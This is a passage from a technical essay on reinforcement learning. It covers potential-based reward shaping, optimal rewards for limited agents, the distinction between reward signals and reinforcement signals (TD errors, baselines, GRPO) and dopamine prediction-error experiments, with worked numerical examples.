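The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. From a given start, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies, including which one is best.

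In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, we can set the potential to 10 for Right and 0 for Top and Left.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top to Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left to Top | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top to Right | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Right to Top | 2 | −10 | −8 |

Under the new rewards, an agent that starts from Top and always goes right receives 9, −8, 9, −8 and so on. Its return is (9 − 0.9 × 8)/(1 − 0.81) = 9.47, the same as before. Always going left still returns 5.26. The value of Right falls by its potential, from 10.53 to 0.53. Someone who saw only the new rewards might take the −8 for a punishment, although the same move used to earn 2 and the goal has not changed.

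The new rewards do change the choice of an agent that looks only one move ahead. It now goes right for 9, whereas with the original rewards it would go left for 1 instead of right for 0. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because the best move from each state then has the highest immediate expected reward. A designer who already had that function would not need a learner, but a rough guess can be used instead. In one grid task that Klassen describes, moves go in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

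The same guidance does not have to be in the reward at all. Suppose a learner adjusts its value estimates V using the temporal-difference error. With shaped rewards, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This rearranges to r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)], which is the error of a learner that receives only the original reward but whose estimates are higher by Φ. A designer can therefore produce the same errors either by adding the bonus to every reward or by adding the potentials once to the learner's initial estimates.

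The guarantee can fail when a task ends, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then no longer shrinks to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, and with γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for the exit that earns 0 and 109 for the exit that earns 100. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. The leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) also explains why only the scale of the rewards can vary in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which applies to rankings of histories of every length.

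Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other kind of change preserves the optimal policies in every environment, though many more may do so in a particular one. For example, going right is still the best policy if the reward for returning from Right is raised to 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. This matters for inferring a reward function from behaviour, because optimal behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same optimal policies. Watching the same agent in several tasks can narrow the choice.

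### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho compare such changes to turning an active sentence into a passive one, which alters the form but keeps the meaning. They propose that rewards are a notation for writing down a goal, so shaping changes the notation. On their account, the notation's meaning is a preference over policies. Rewards combine across time and chance to give values, much as words combine to give sentences, and the values rank the policies.

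Two notations can have the same meaning without being equally useful. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to eat out less. Cooking at home more is nearly the same goal, but it is easier to plan for because she can start with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid. Notation also makes goals easier to combine. Suppose a rat knows one route to a large cheese that passes a small blue cheese, and another that passes a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning a route, it can collect all three.

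Abel and Ho treat a goal's meaning as an ordering of policies, but when they discuss shaping they refer only to the optimal behaviour. Potential-based shaping preserves both, so the difference doesn't matter there. It does matter for a reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other, which can keep the best policy but reorder all the others. Whether the goal's meaning stays the same then depends on which of the two has to be preserved.

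The comparison with language fits best when a designer writes rewards for a machine. A sentence has meaning because people use and interpret it, whereas an animal can learn from its rewards without anyone interpreting them. Abel and Ho could reply that the way rewards guide learning and choice takes the place of an interpreter. The meaning of a reward would then depend on the system that uses it, and therefore on what counts as part of the agent.

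### Who computes the reward

Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment even when it happens inside the same body as the agent. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to animals and robots. The agent in the theory is only the component that learns from reward. The critic, which turns states into reward signals, belongs to the agent's environment, even though in an animal it is part of the nervous system. The agent's actions can also be internal, such as releasing a hormone.

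*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) divides the environment into external and internal parts and places the source of all reward signals in the internal part. On this account, when an animal finds cheese, the reward signal comes from the animal's own critic responding to the cheese, not from the cheese itself.

In software, the boundary between agent and environment doesn't have to be a physical one. The code that scores a game of chess and the code that learns from the score can run on the same chip and share the same memory. The scoring code is still part of the environment because the learner cannot change how the game is scored.

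Knowing where the computation takes place does not tell us whose goal it expresses. When a goal is what Bowling and colleagues call objective, the designer holds the preferences and may observe things that the agent cannot. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot that detects only dirt might watch it through a camera and penalise it for breaking a vase, even if nothing the robot detects would reveal the damage.

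Bowling and colleagues consider two ways to communicate such a goal, and adopt the second. The designer can send the reward and the discount factor separately, or send rewards that are already discounted, which the agent adds up. If a can is worth 7 and γ is 0.9, the second method has the designer send 7 for a can on the first step, 6.3 for one on the second and 4.13 for one on the sixth. The number depends on when the can arrives, although the designer values cans the same way throughout.

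### Rewards chosen for a limited agent

Once the designer and the agent are separate, the designer's measure of success may not be the right reward for the agent. Singh and colleagues studied this with evolution as the designer. They scored each simulated agent's whole lifetime with a fitness function. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that led to the highest average fitness across a range of environments when the agent learned from it.

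In their first experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between environments. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents used Q-learning for 75,000 steps with γ = 0.99. The best reward function was:

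| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore received slightly less reward when it was also thirsty, although thirst did not count toward fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on hunger included such a penalty. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

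The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the single step when the box was half-open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes relatively attractive even when they were empty. The agent practised throughout the first half and began eating at close to its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent given the best reward based only on hunger still had to learn that opening a box led to food.

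In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) put a human designer in evolution's place and asked why a different reward should help. They argued that agents have limits, such as how far ahead they can plan, and that a well-chosen reward can make up for some of them.

They tested this with a simulated bird in three short corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm. Reaching a worm could require planning eight steps ahead, so a bird that looked ahead fewer steps sometimes saw no reward and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current location:

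bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The bonus made the bird search systematically. The researchers adjusted the weight of the bonus for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference to a bird that did not plan or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead, but it helped a great deal at the depths in between. At some depths, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

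Three other experiments left the planning depth unlimited and restricted what the bird could observe or model. In one, it could not see the worm until it reached it. In another, it could not tell apart two locations in a dark room. In the last, a fan blew it backwards, and its model of the world could not represent the connection between the wind and the position of the worm. The results are in worms per step:

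| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for that task | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Less limited agent, or best route around the obstacle | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the hidden worm, the bird given the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. With the best reward found, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the bonus for neglected actions, the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps. In the dark room, the bird with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The bird took the long way round when it was penalized for being where its model made errors.

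Sorg and colleagues measured these gains on four worm tasks that they built to expose particular limits. They found the rewards by running the agent repeatedly in the environment where they would test it, which few designers can do with a robot in a real building. There is some evidence that the rewards are not tied to a single task, since an agent using the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 in the fan task, close to the 0.0806 it earned with the reward tuned for the fan. A fifth experiment used a standard problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every setting except the one with the crudest value estimates.

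Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus for neglected actions can change which policy is best. A more capable agent with the same weights might therefore seek out neglected actions at the expense of worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

The bonus could instead be described as part of the bird's method of exploration, with the number of worms still as its reward. The bird would behave identically under either description. But under this one, the learner maximises a sum that includes the bonus, while the designer judges the learner by a sum that does not. Both are sums of a single number, so the experiments are not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. They do show that "the reward" is ambiguous when the learner maximises one sum and the designer measures success by another.

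### The number in memory

In an ordinary computer, a program computes the reward at each step and writes it to memory, where the learning algorithm reads it. An engineer can find the address, print the contents and overwrite them. Reward therefore seems least like a matter of description here, even though a designer can rescale, shape or replace the numbers.

The memory holds a pattern of electrical states. The pattern that represents 7 in the standard 32-bit format for numbers with a fractional part represents 1,088,421,888 in the usual format for whole numbers, so it counts as a 7 only because of how the program uses it. The program could also move the number to another address or store it in another format, and the agent would learn the same things. A log may contain an identical copy, but that copy is not a reward signal because nothing learns from it. The number that the learner uses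 is a reward signal because it scores the agent's experience and the learner works to increase the sum of these scores.

Other machines can pursue the same goal without storing a reward at each step. A chess program that searches for a forced checkmate only needs to recognise checkmate. A theorist can still describe the program as maximising a reward of +1 for a win.

The best argument for calling the stored number the reward is that the agent learns from that number even when the designer entered it by mistake. Suppose a designer means to give 2 for returning from Right but types 0.2. With γ = 0.9, always going right then returns 0.95 and always going left returns 5.26, so a competent learner will go left. The designer still intends 2, but that intention has no effect on the agent. Anyone who wants to predict or correct the agent's behaviour has to look at the number in the machine, which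 is also what Sutton's phrase "received scalar signal" describes. Other materials could do the same job, but the stored number is still the reward, just as a wooden pawn is still a pawn even though a bottle top could replace it.

This argument succeeds for the reward signal. In such a machine, the number the learner receives is the reward signal for that step, and it does not stand for some truer reward. Barto recommends the term "reward signal" because it distinguishes the number from the objects and events that neuroscientists call rewards.

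The argument does not carry over to the goal, because the goal depends partly on rewards for moves that the agent never makes, and the stored numbers do not include those rewards. An agent that always goes right will only ever find 0 and 2 in memory. If going left earned 3 instead of 1, the agent would find the same numbers, but it would now be following the worse policy, with a return of 9.47 instead of the 15.79 it would get by always going left.

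A defender of the physical view can include the code that computes the rewards, because that code determines what the agent would have received for going left. That is a good reply for this machine, but if a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, the rule is in the person's head, not in the robot. Two programs can also contain different rules, one giving 0 and 2 and the other 9 and −8, and still express the same ranking of policies.

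Even the stored number can be described in two ways. Suppose the program computes a reward of 7 and a hardware fault turns it into a 3 before the learner uses it. The agent received a reward of 3 if the faulty memory belongs to the environment, but it received a 7 and misread it if the memory is part of the agent. The electrical events and the resulting update are identical in both cases. Under Sutton and Barto's test, the memory belongs to the environment, provided the agent cannot write to it and so interfere with its own reward. That boundary is sensible, but it depends on what the agent can control, which an engineer could not discover from the contents of the memory alone.

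## Reward signals and reinforcement signals in learning algorithms

A learning algorithm rarely determines what to change from the reward alone. An agent that expects a reward of 7 may learn nothing from receiving it, while a reward of 0 can change its behaviour a great deal. In their textbook's chapter on neuroscience, Sutton and Barto therefore separate two signals. The reward signal, together with the environment, defines the problem the agent is trying to solve. The reinforcement signal directs the changes that a learning algorithm makes to the agent's policy, value estimates or model of the environment.

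Their chapter on psychology defines reinforcement more exactly. A learning algorithm stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. For each update, it computes a direction in which to move them, and the reinforcement signal is the number that multiplies this direction, possibly along with constants such as a learning rate. A positive signal moves the parameters in that direction, a negative signal moves them the opposite way, and a signal of 0 leaves them unchanged.

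Reward signals and reinforcement signals are easy to confuse because both are usually single numbers. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) states that all reinforcement learning models use a scalar reinforcement signal to direct learning. The reward hypothesis, however, is a claim about the reward signal.

### Learning from prediction errors

A simple example comes from research on conditioning, in which animals learn that one event predicts another. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, describe a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. The animal keeps a prediction V of the reward that follows each stimulus, such as a bell. When a reward r arrives, the model moves V by a fraction α of the prediction error:

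δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

If α is 0.5 and food counts as a reward of 1, the prediction for the bell rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The food is the same on every trial, but the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

Suppose a dog has fully learned that a bell predicts food, and a light then starts to appear with the bell. The model adds up the predictions for everything present, so the bell contributes 1 and the light 0. The food brings a reward of 1, which matches the total prediction, so the error is 0 and the dog should learn nothing about the light. In the model, a reward can therefore arrive without reinforcing anything. Leon Kamin found an effect of this kind in animals in the 1960s and called it blocking, though Daw and Tobler point out that blocking has other possible explanations.

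The Rescorla-Wagner model fails when a stimulus predicts another stimulus instead of a reward. If a click regularly comes before the bell, a dog can learn to salivate at the click, even on trials where no food follows. On those trials, the click and the bell together predict 1 and the reward is 0, so the error is −1. Under the model, the click should become a sign that food is not coming.

The temporal-difference (TD) error avoids this mistake by including the value of the next state:

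δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the bell follows the click, the reward is 0 but the bell has a value of 1, so the error is positive and the click gains value. Sutton and Barto call the contribution of r primary reinforcement, and the contribution of γV(s′) − V(s) conditioned reinforcement. Daw and Tobler give the example of a waiter who takes away a glass of wine with a few sips left in it. The error is negative because the drinker's expected future reward has dropped, even though nothing unpleasant has happened yet. If the waiter spills hot coffee on her instead, the error is negative because the reward itself is negative.

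An animal does not know the probability of each reward and each next state. Niv explains that it instead treats the ones that occur as a sample. Individual prediction errors can therefore persist after learning is complete. If a coin toss decides between a reward of 1 and nothing, the correct prediction is 0.5 and the error is always 0.5 or −0.5. The prediction keeps moving up and down unless the learning rate shrinks.

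### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

Suppose a cue appears, a short wait follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. A prediction error can occur when the cue appears, when the wait begins and when the reward arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the cue and the wait both start with a value of 0. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the state before it stays at 0.

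On the first trial, the only error is 1 − 0 = 1, at the reward. This raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the cue to the wait produces an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the cue to 0.25. The reward now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the cue produces an error for the first time, because its value is 0.25 and the state before it has a value of 0.

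| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the wait | Error at the reward | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1 |

The errors on each trial add up to 1, because each value is added once and subtracted once. Learning changes only the timing of the errors. By the tenth trial, almost all the reinforcement comes at the cue, when the learner receives no reward.

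If the experimenter withholds the reward on trial 11, the error at the usual reward time is about −1. The reward signal at that moment is 0, as it was during the wait, when the error was close to 0. The same reward can therefore have very different effects on what the agent learns, depending on what the agent expected.

### Actors, critics and baselines

In an actor–critic algorithm, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates values. The critic computes a TD error from the reward and its estimates, and both parts learn from this error. The critic adjusts its estimates to bring the errors closer to 0, while the actor adjusts its choices to make positive errors more likely. In the network that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor has no direct access to the reward signal.

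The three-state example shows how much the two signals can differ. With γ = 0.9, suppose the critic has correct values for an agent that always goes left: 5.26 for Top, 4.74 for Left and 6.74 for Right. If the agent goes left, it receives a reward of 1, but the error is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 − 5.26 = 0. If it goes right, it receives a reward of 0, but the error is 0.9 × 6.74 − 5.26 = 0.80. The actor therefore becomes more likely to go right, which is the better policy, even though going left gives more immediate reward.

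Policy-gradient methods can learn without estimating the value of each state. They directly adjust the probabilities of actions to increase expected return. In a task with one action and one reward, the simplest rule multiplies the adjustment by the reward, so the reward signal and the reinforcement signal are the same number. When an action leads to several rewards, the simplest rule multiplies the adjustment by their sum, so the two signals are no longer the same.

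Designers often compute the reinforcement signal by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from the reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, each half the time. It stores a preference for each action, and a higher preference makes an action more likely. With a learning rate of 1, the update rule raises the preference for the chosen action by half the reinforcement signal and lowers the other by the same amount.

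If the agent chooses A and receives 0.6, the rule without a baseline raises A's preference by 0.3 and lowers B's by 0.3, so the probability of A rises from 50 to 65 per cent. With a baseline of 0.8, the agent's average reward so far, the reinforcement signal is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the probability of A falls from 50 to 45 per cent even though the reward was positive.

It may seem that the two rules are solving different problems, but they make the same change on average. Suppose B always gives 1.0:

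| Action chosen | Reward | Change in A's preference, no baseline | Change in A's preference, baseline of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With a baseline, the rule moves the preference for A in the right direction whichever action is chosen, whereas without one it often moves the preference the wrong way and later choices have to correct the error. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action never changes the average update, but a good one makes the updates vary less.

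The example also shows why the sign of a reward means less than the sign of a reinforcement signal. If a designer subtracts 2 from every reward, A gives −1.4 and B gives −1.0. B is still better by 0.4, so the goal is the same. But without a baseline, the rule now makes any action the agent chooses less likely, even B. If the baseline also drops by 2, the updates are the same as before the subtraction.

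### Group-relative updates in language models

Some methods for training language models calculate the baseline from the rewards for several answers to the same question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, a scoring program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.

Suppose a model gives four answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. If one is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a reinforcement signal of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If three are correct, the average is 0.75 and each correct answer gets 0.25. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every signal is 0. The total reward is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, but neither produces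 a reward-driven update. The model may still change for other reasons, such as a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

The usual form of GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 then get signals of +1 and −1, and two answers with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 get almost the same signals. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this division changes how much each question counts in the average update, so training no longer follows the average reward exactly. To notice this, an engineer would need to record the rewards separately from the signals that drive the updates.

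### Planning with rewards

An agent that has a model of its environment can use rewards without changing its parameters. In the three-state example, it can imagine going left and back, for a discounted total of 1, or going right and back, for a total of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. It compares these totals and goes right, without needing a reinforcement signal to strengthen that choice.

If the agent learns that the reward for the trip back from Right has fallen to 1, the second total falls to 0.9 and the agent can go left at once. An agent that relies on stored values would still have 10.53 for Right. It would keep going right until enough low-reward trips had lowered that number.

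Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habits. To tell them apart, they can train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and then test whether the animal still works for the food before it can learn from the new result. Sutton and Barto compare goal-directed behaviour to planning with a model, and habits to choosing actions using stored values or a stored policy.

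An agent that plans still needs learning signals, because it has to learn its model. It can learn the model without any reward, by predicting the next state and correcting its mistakes. Some planners also update stored values using imagined experience, and the TD errors from that experience are then reinforcement signals. But reward can guide a choice even without such an update.

### Reinforcement in psychology

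The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that led to it. B. F. Skinner defined positive reinforcement as occurring when the consequences of a behaviour make it more frequent, and punishment as occurring when they make it less frequent. These definitions refer only to the effect on behaviour, so a reinforcing consequence need not be pleasant.

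By Skinner's standard, the reward of 0.6 in the policy-gradient example reinforces action A when there is no baseline and punishes it when the baseline is 0.8. His term "reinforcement" is therefore closer to Sutton and Barto's reinforcement signal than to their reward signal. The match is not exact, because Skinner's "negative reinforcement", in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, corresponds to a positive reinforcement signal. For example, if an agent expects one more second of an alarm, worth −1, and switches the alarm off, the reward is 0 and the TD error is 0 − (−1) = +1.

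The word "reinforcement" has also changed meaning. Schoenfeld (1995) explains in *“Reinforcement” in behavior theory* that Pavlov used it to describe how a stimulus such as food relates to one such as a bell. Later researchers made it central to explaining how consequences change behaviour, and some looked for a special class of events that could reinforce it. Schoenfeld concludes that any stimulus can serve as a reinforcer.

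Defining reinforcement by its effect risks circularity. If food is a reinforcer only because it made lever pressing more frequent, then calling it a reinforcer does not explain the increase. In 1950, Paul Meehl suggested avoiding this problem by requiring that a reinforcer also work in other situations. Food that increases lever pressing should then also increase, say, running down an alley, and this prediction could be false.

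*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* distinguishes reward from reinforcement by the kind of behaviour each supports. In this account, reward depends on the emotional experience of an outcome, which lets an animal pursue that outcome according to its current needs. Reinforcement strengthens a link between a stimulus and a movement, producing habits without relying on emotional feedback. This resembles the contrast between planning and stored policies, but it differs from Sutton and Barto's distinction between reward and reinforcement. Their reward signal defines the problem both for agents that plan and for agents that follow stored policies, and neither has to feel it.

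### Latent learning

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment that seemed to show learning without reinforcement. They gave hungry rats one trial a day in a maze. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes an experiment in which Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze over 17 days. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found any improved only a little. The third group performed like the rats that never found food until day 11, when they first found food at the end of the maze. On day 12 they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had already learned the layout but had no reason to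 use it before they found food.

Psychologists call this latent learning. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* traces the distinction between what an animal has learned and what it does to the experiment. Ormrod (2008) writes that such results cast doubt on Thorndike's law of effect, because reinforcement may matter less for learning than behaviourists had thought.

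A simple TD learner would not have improved so quickly. If every location starts with a value of 0, the first food changes only the value of the last location before it. On the next trial the change reaches the location before that, so a path with ten choices would need about ten rewarded trials before the first choice improved. Eligibility traces, fading records of the states an agent has recently visited, let one error update the whole path, which makes the result weaker evidence against reinforcement. But a trace also gives credit to any dead ends the rat entered on its way to the food, so it does not easily explain why one meal helped as much as eleven. A rat with a map of the maze could plan a direct route as soon as it knew where the food was.

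The rats may not have learned entirely "without reinforcement". They received no food, but leaving the maze or exploring somewhere new may have been rewarding, which would also explain why the rats that never found food improved a little. Sutton and Barto's definition of a reinforcement signal also includes signals that change a model of the environment. If the rats built their map by correcting wrong predictions about what lay around each corner, those corrections come close to reinforcement in this broad sense, even though they had nothing to do with food. The experiment is better evidence that animals can learn without a reward the experimenter controls than that they can learn without any signal to direct the learning.

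### Whether the two signals are really one

Many scientists use "reward" and "reinforcement" as synonyms, and there is a mathematical reason to think the distinction matters little. The TD error has the same form as a reward with potential-based shaping, with the value estimates as the potentials, so it ranks policies as the original reward does and can be seen as another way to write that reward. In the actor–critic example, the errors are 0.80 for going right from Top and 0 for every other move. If we treat them as rewards, always going right returns 4.21 and always going left returns 0. The original returns were 9.47 and 5.26, which also differ by 4.21.

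The equivalence holds only while the value estimates stay fixed, and learning changes them. Once the agent always goes right and the critic's estimates have adjusted, the error for going right is 0 and the error for going left is −0.80. If these errors were the reward, the agent's problem would have changed during training, although nobody had altered the task. We also could not say that the critic's first estimates were poor guides to the best policy, because an estimate can be wrong only relative to a reward signal it is supposed to predict.

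A second reason to merge reward signals and reinforcement signals is that in a learner that does not plan, reward can affect later behaviour only through the updates it causes. Two reward functions that produce identical updates will train identical agents. Finding out what training did to an agent, including what goals it acquired, therefore requires looking at the reinforcement signals. An engineer who knows only that a language model's answers all received a reward of 1 cannot tell whether the model learned anything from them.

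A record of reinforcement cannot replace a record of reward. Engineers often stop training a chess program before they put it to use. Its parameters no longer change, so there is no reinforcement signal, but a win is still worth +1 and a loss −1, and these numbers still measure how well it plays. Separate terms also let us say that a learning rule with a baseline and one without solve the same problem, and that the first usually solves it with fewer updates in the wrong direction.

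The distinction between reward signals and reinforcement signals matters most for the reward hypothesis when no designer's code is available to inspect. Finding a signal that drives learning in an animal, as many researchers think dopamine does, provides evidence about reinforcement. The signal may depend on reward, but its size also depends on what the animal expected, so it cannot by itself show what the animal's reward is or whether a single reward signal exists.

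## What dopamine neurons report

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Almost all of these neurons have their cell bodies in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to much of the forebrain, including the striatum, which helps to select actions. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have thought that short bursts and pauses in the firing of these neurons carry a reward prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though it has attracted some controversy. If this idea is right, dopamine is a reinforcement signal, not the reward itself.

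### A light, a lever and a drop of juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) made the idea widely known. Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Most of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a piece of apple or received fruit juice, and the burst was much the same for both rewards. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not have this effect.

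In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. At first, the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons almost stopped firing when the juice was due.

| Situation | When the light comes on | When juice is due |
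|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | No light | Burst |
| Light predicts juice, and juice arrives | Burst | No change |
| Light predicts juice, but none arrives | Burst | Pause |

These neurons responded to a light that predicted juice but not to juice that the monkey had learned to expect, whereas a signal of reward itself should occur whenever the monkey gets juice and at no other time. The pause is especially informative because the monkey received nothing then or a moment earlier, when the neurons were firing normally. The pattern matches the temporal-difference (TD) error, which moves from the reward to the cue during learning and turns negative when an expected reward fails to arrive.

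The pause came more than a second after the light, with no other event to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the delay. Schultz and colleagues modelled this by giving each cue a series of internal signals, one for each time step after it. Each signal had its own adjustable weight, so the model could learn to predict juice at a particular step. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such delays.

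In a further experiment, the neurons fired a burst when juice came half a second earlier or later than usual. They also paused at the time the juice usually came if it was late, but not if it was early. The early juice must have cancelled the prediction, because otherwise the neurons would have paused in that case too.

Dopamine responses don't match the TD error perfectly. In the simplest TD model, the response to the cue should grow as the response to the reward shrinks. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that the response to the cue grows faster than this in experiments. This counts against that model, but another way of learning predictions could still produce reward prediction errors.

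The neurons' responses also depend on what an animal perceives, not just on what is physically present. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes monkeys that had to report whether they had detected a faint stimulus. Their dopamine neurons responded to the stimulus when the monkeys reported detecting it, but not when they did not. This makes sense for a prediction error, because a cue cannot change an animal's expectations if the animal has not noticed it.

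### Creating an error artificially

Recordings show that dopamine resembles an error signal, but they don't show that animals learn from it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether they do with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can activate them through an implanted optical fibre. Their studies used 115 female rats, 68 with the gene needed to target dopamine neurons and 47 without it.

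The main experiment used blocking. Rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that they could get sucrose from a port while a sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Since the sound already predicted the sucrose, the sucrose should have caused no prediction error, so the rats should have learned little about the light.

During those four days, the researchers activated one group's dopamine neurons for a second each time the rats received sucrose. They compared this group with rats that received the stimulation between trials and with rats whose dopamine neurons did not respond to it. A day after the last training session, they presented the flashing light without sucrose or stimulation. On the first presentation, the rats whose stimulation had coincided with sucrose spent more time at the port than either comparison group. The difference over all three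 presentations fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel a negative error. After rats had learned that a sound predicted sucrose, the researchers replaced the sucrose with water or, in a later experiment, with nothing. Rats normally then lose interest in the port. Those that received three seconds of stimulation when the sucrose was due spent more time there during the sound than either comparison group (p < 0.001 in both experiments), though less than before the change. When nothing had replaced the sucrose, the difference lasted into the next day, without stimulation. Rats stimulated between trials had received more stimulation but behaved like untreated rats, so the timing of the stimulation mattered.

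Other researchers obtained the opposite effect by briefly silencing dopamine neurons in rats at the time of reward, which mimicked a negative prediction error.

These results support the view that dopamine causes learning, but they leave open whether the stimulation acted as an error or as extra reward, since rats will work for such stimulation on its own. The two possibilities are hard to separate because a learner that stores only values ends up in the same state either way. Suppose sucrose is worth 1 and stimulation adds 0.5 to the prediction error. The rat's prediction will rise until it reaches 1.5, where the natural error of −0.5 cancels the stimulation. If the stimulation instead raised the value of the sucrose to 1.5, the prediction would also settle at 1.5.

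To test whether stimulation added reward, Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two equally attractive sucrose drinks, flavoured with grape and tropical punch, and paired stimulation with only one of them. After eight training sessions, the rats did not prefer that flavour. This counts against the idea that stimulation simply made the sucrose better. But if stimulation added value to whatever came before it, one would also expect that flavour to become more attractive.

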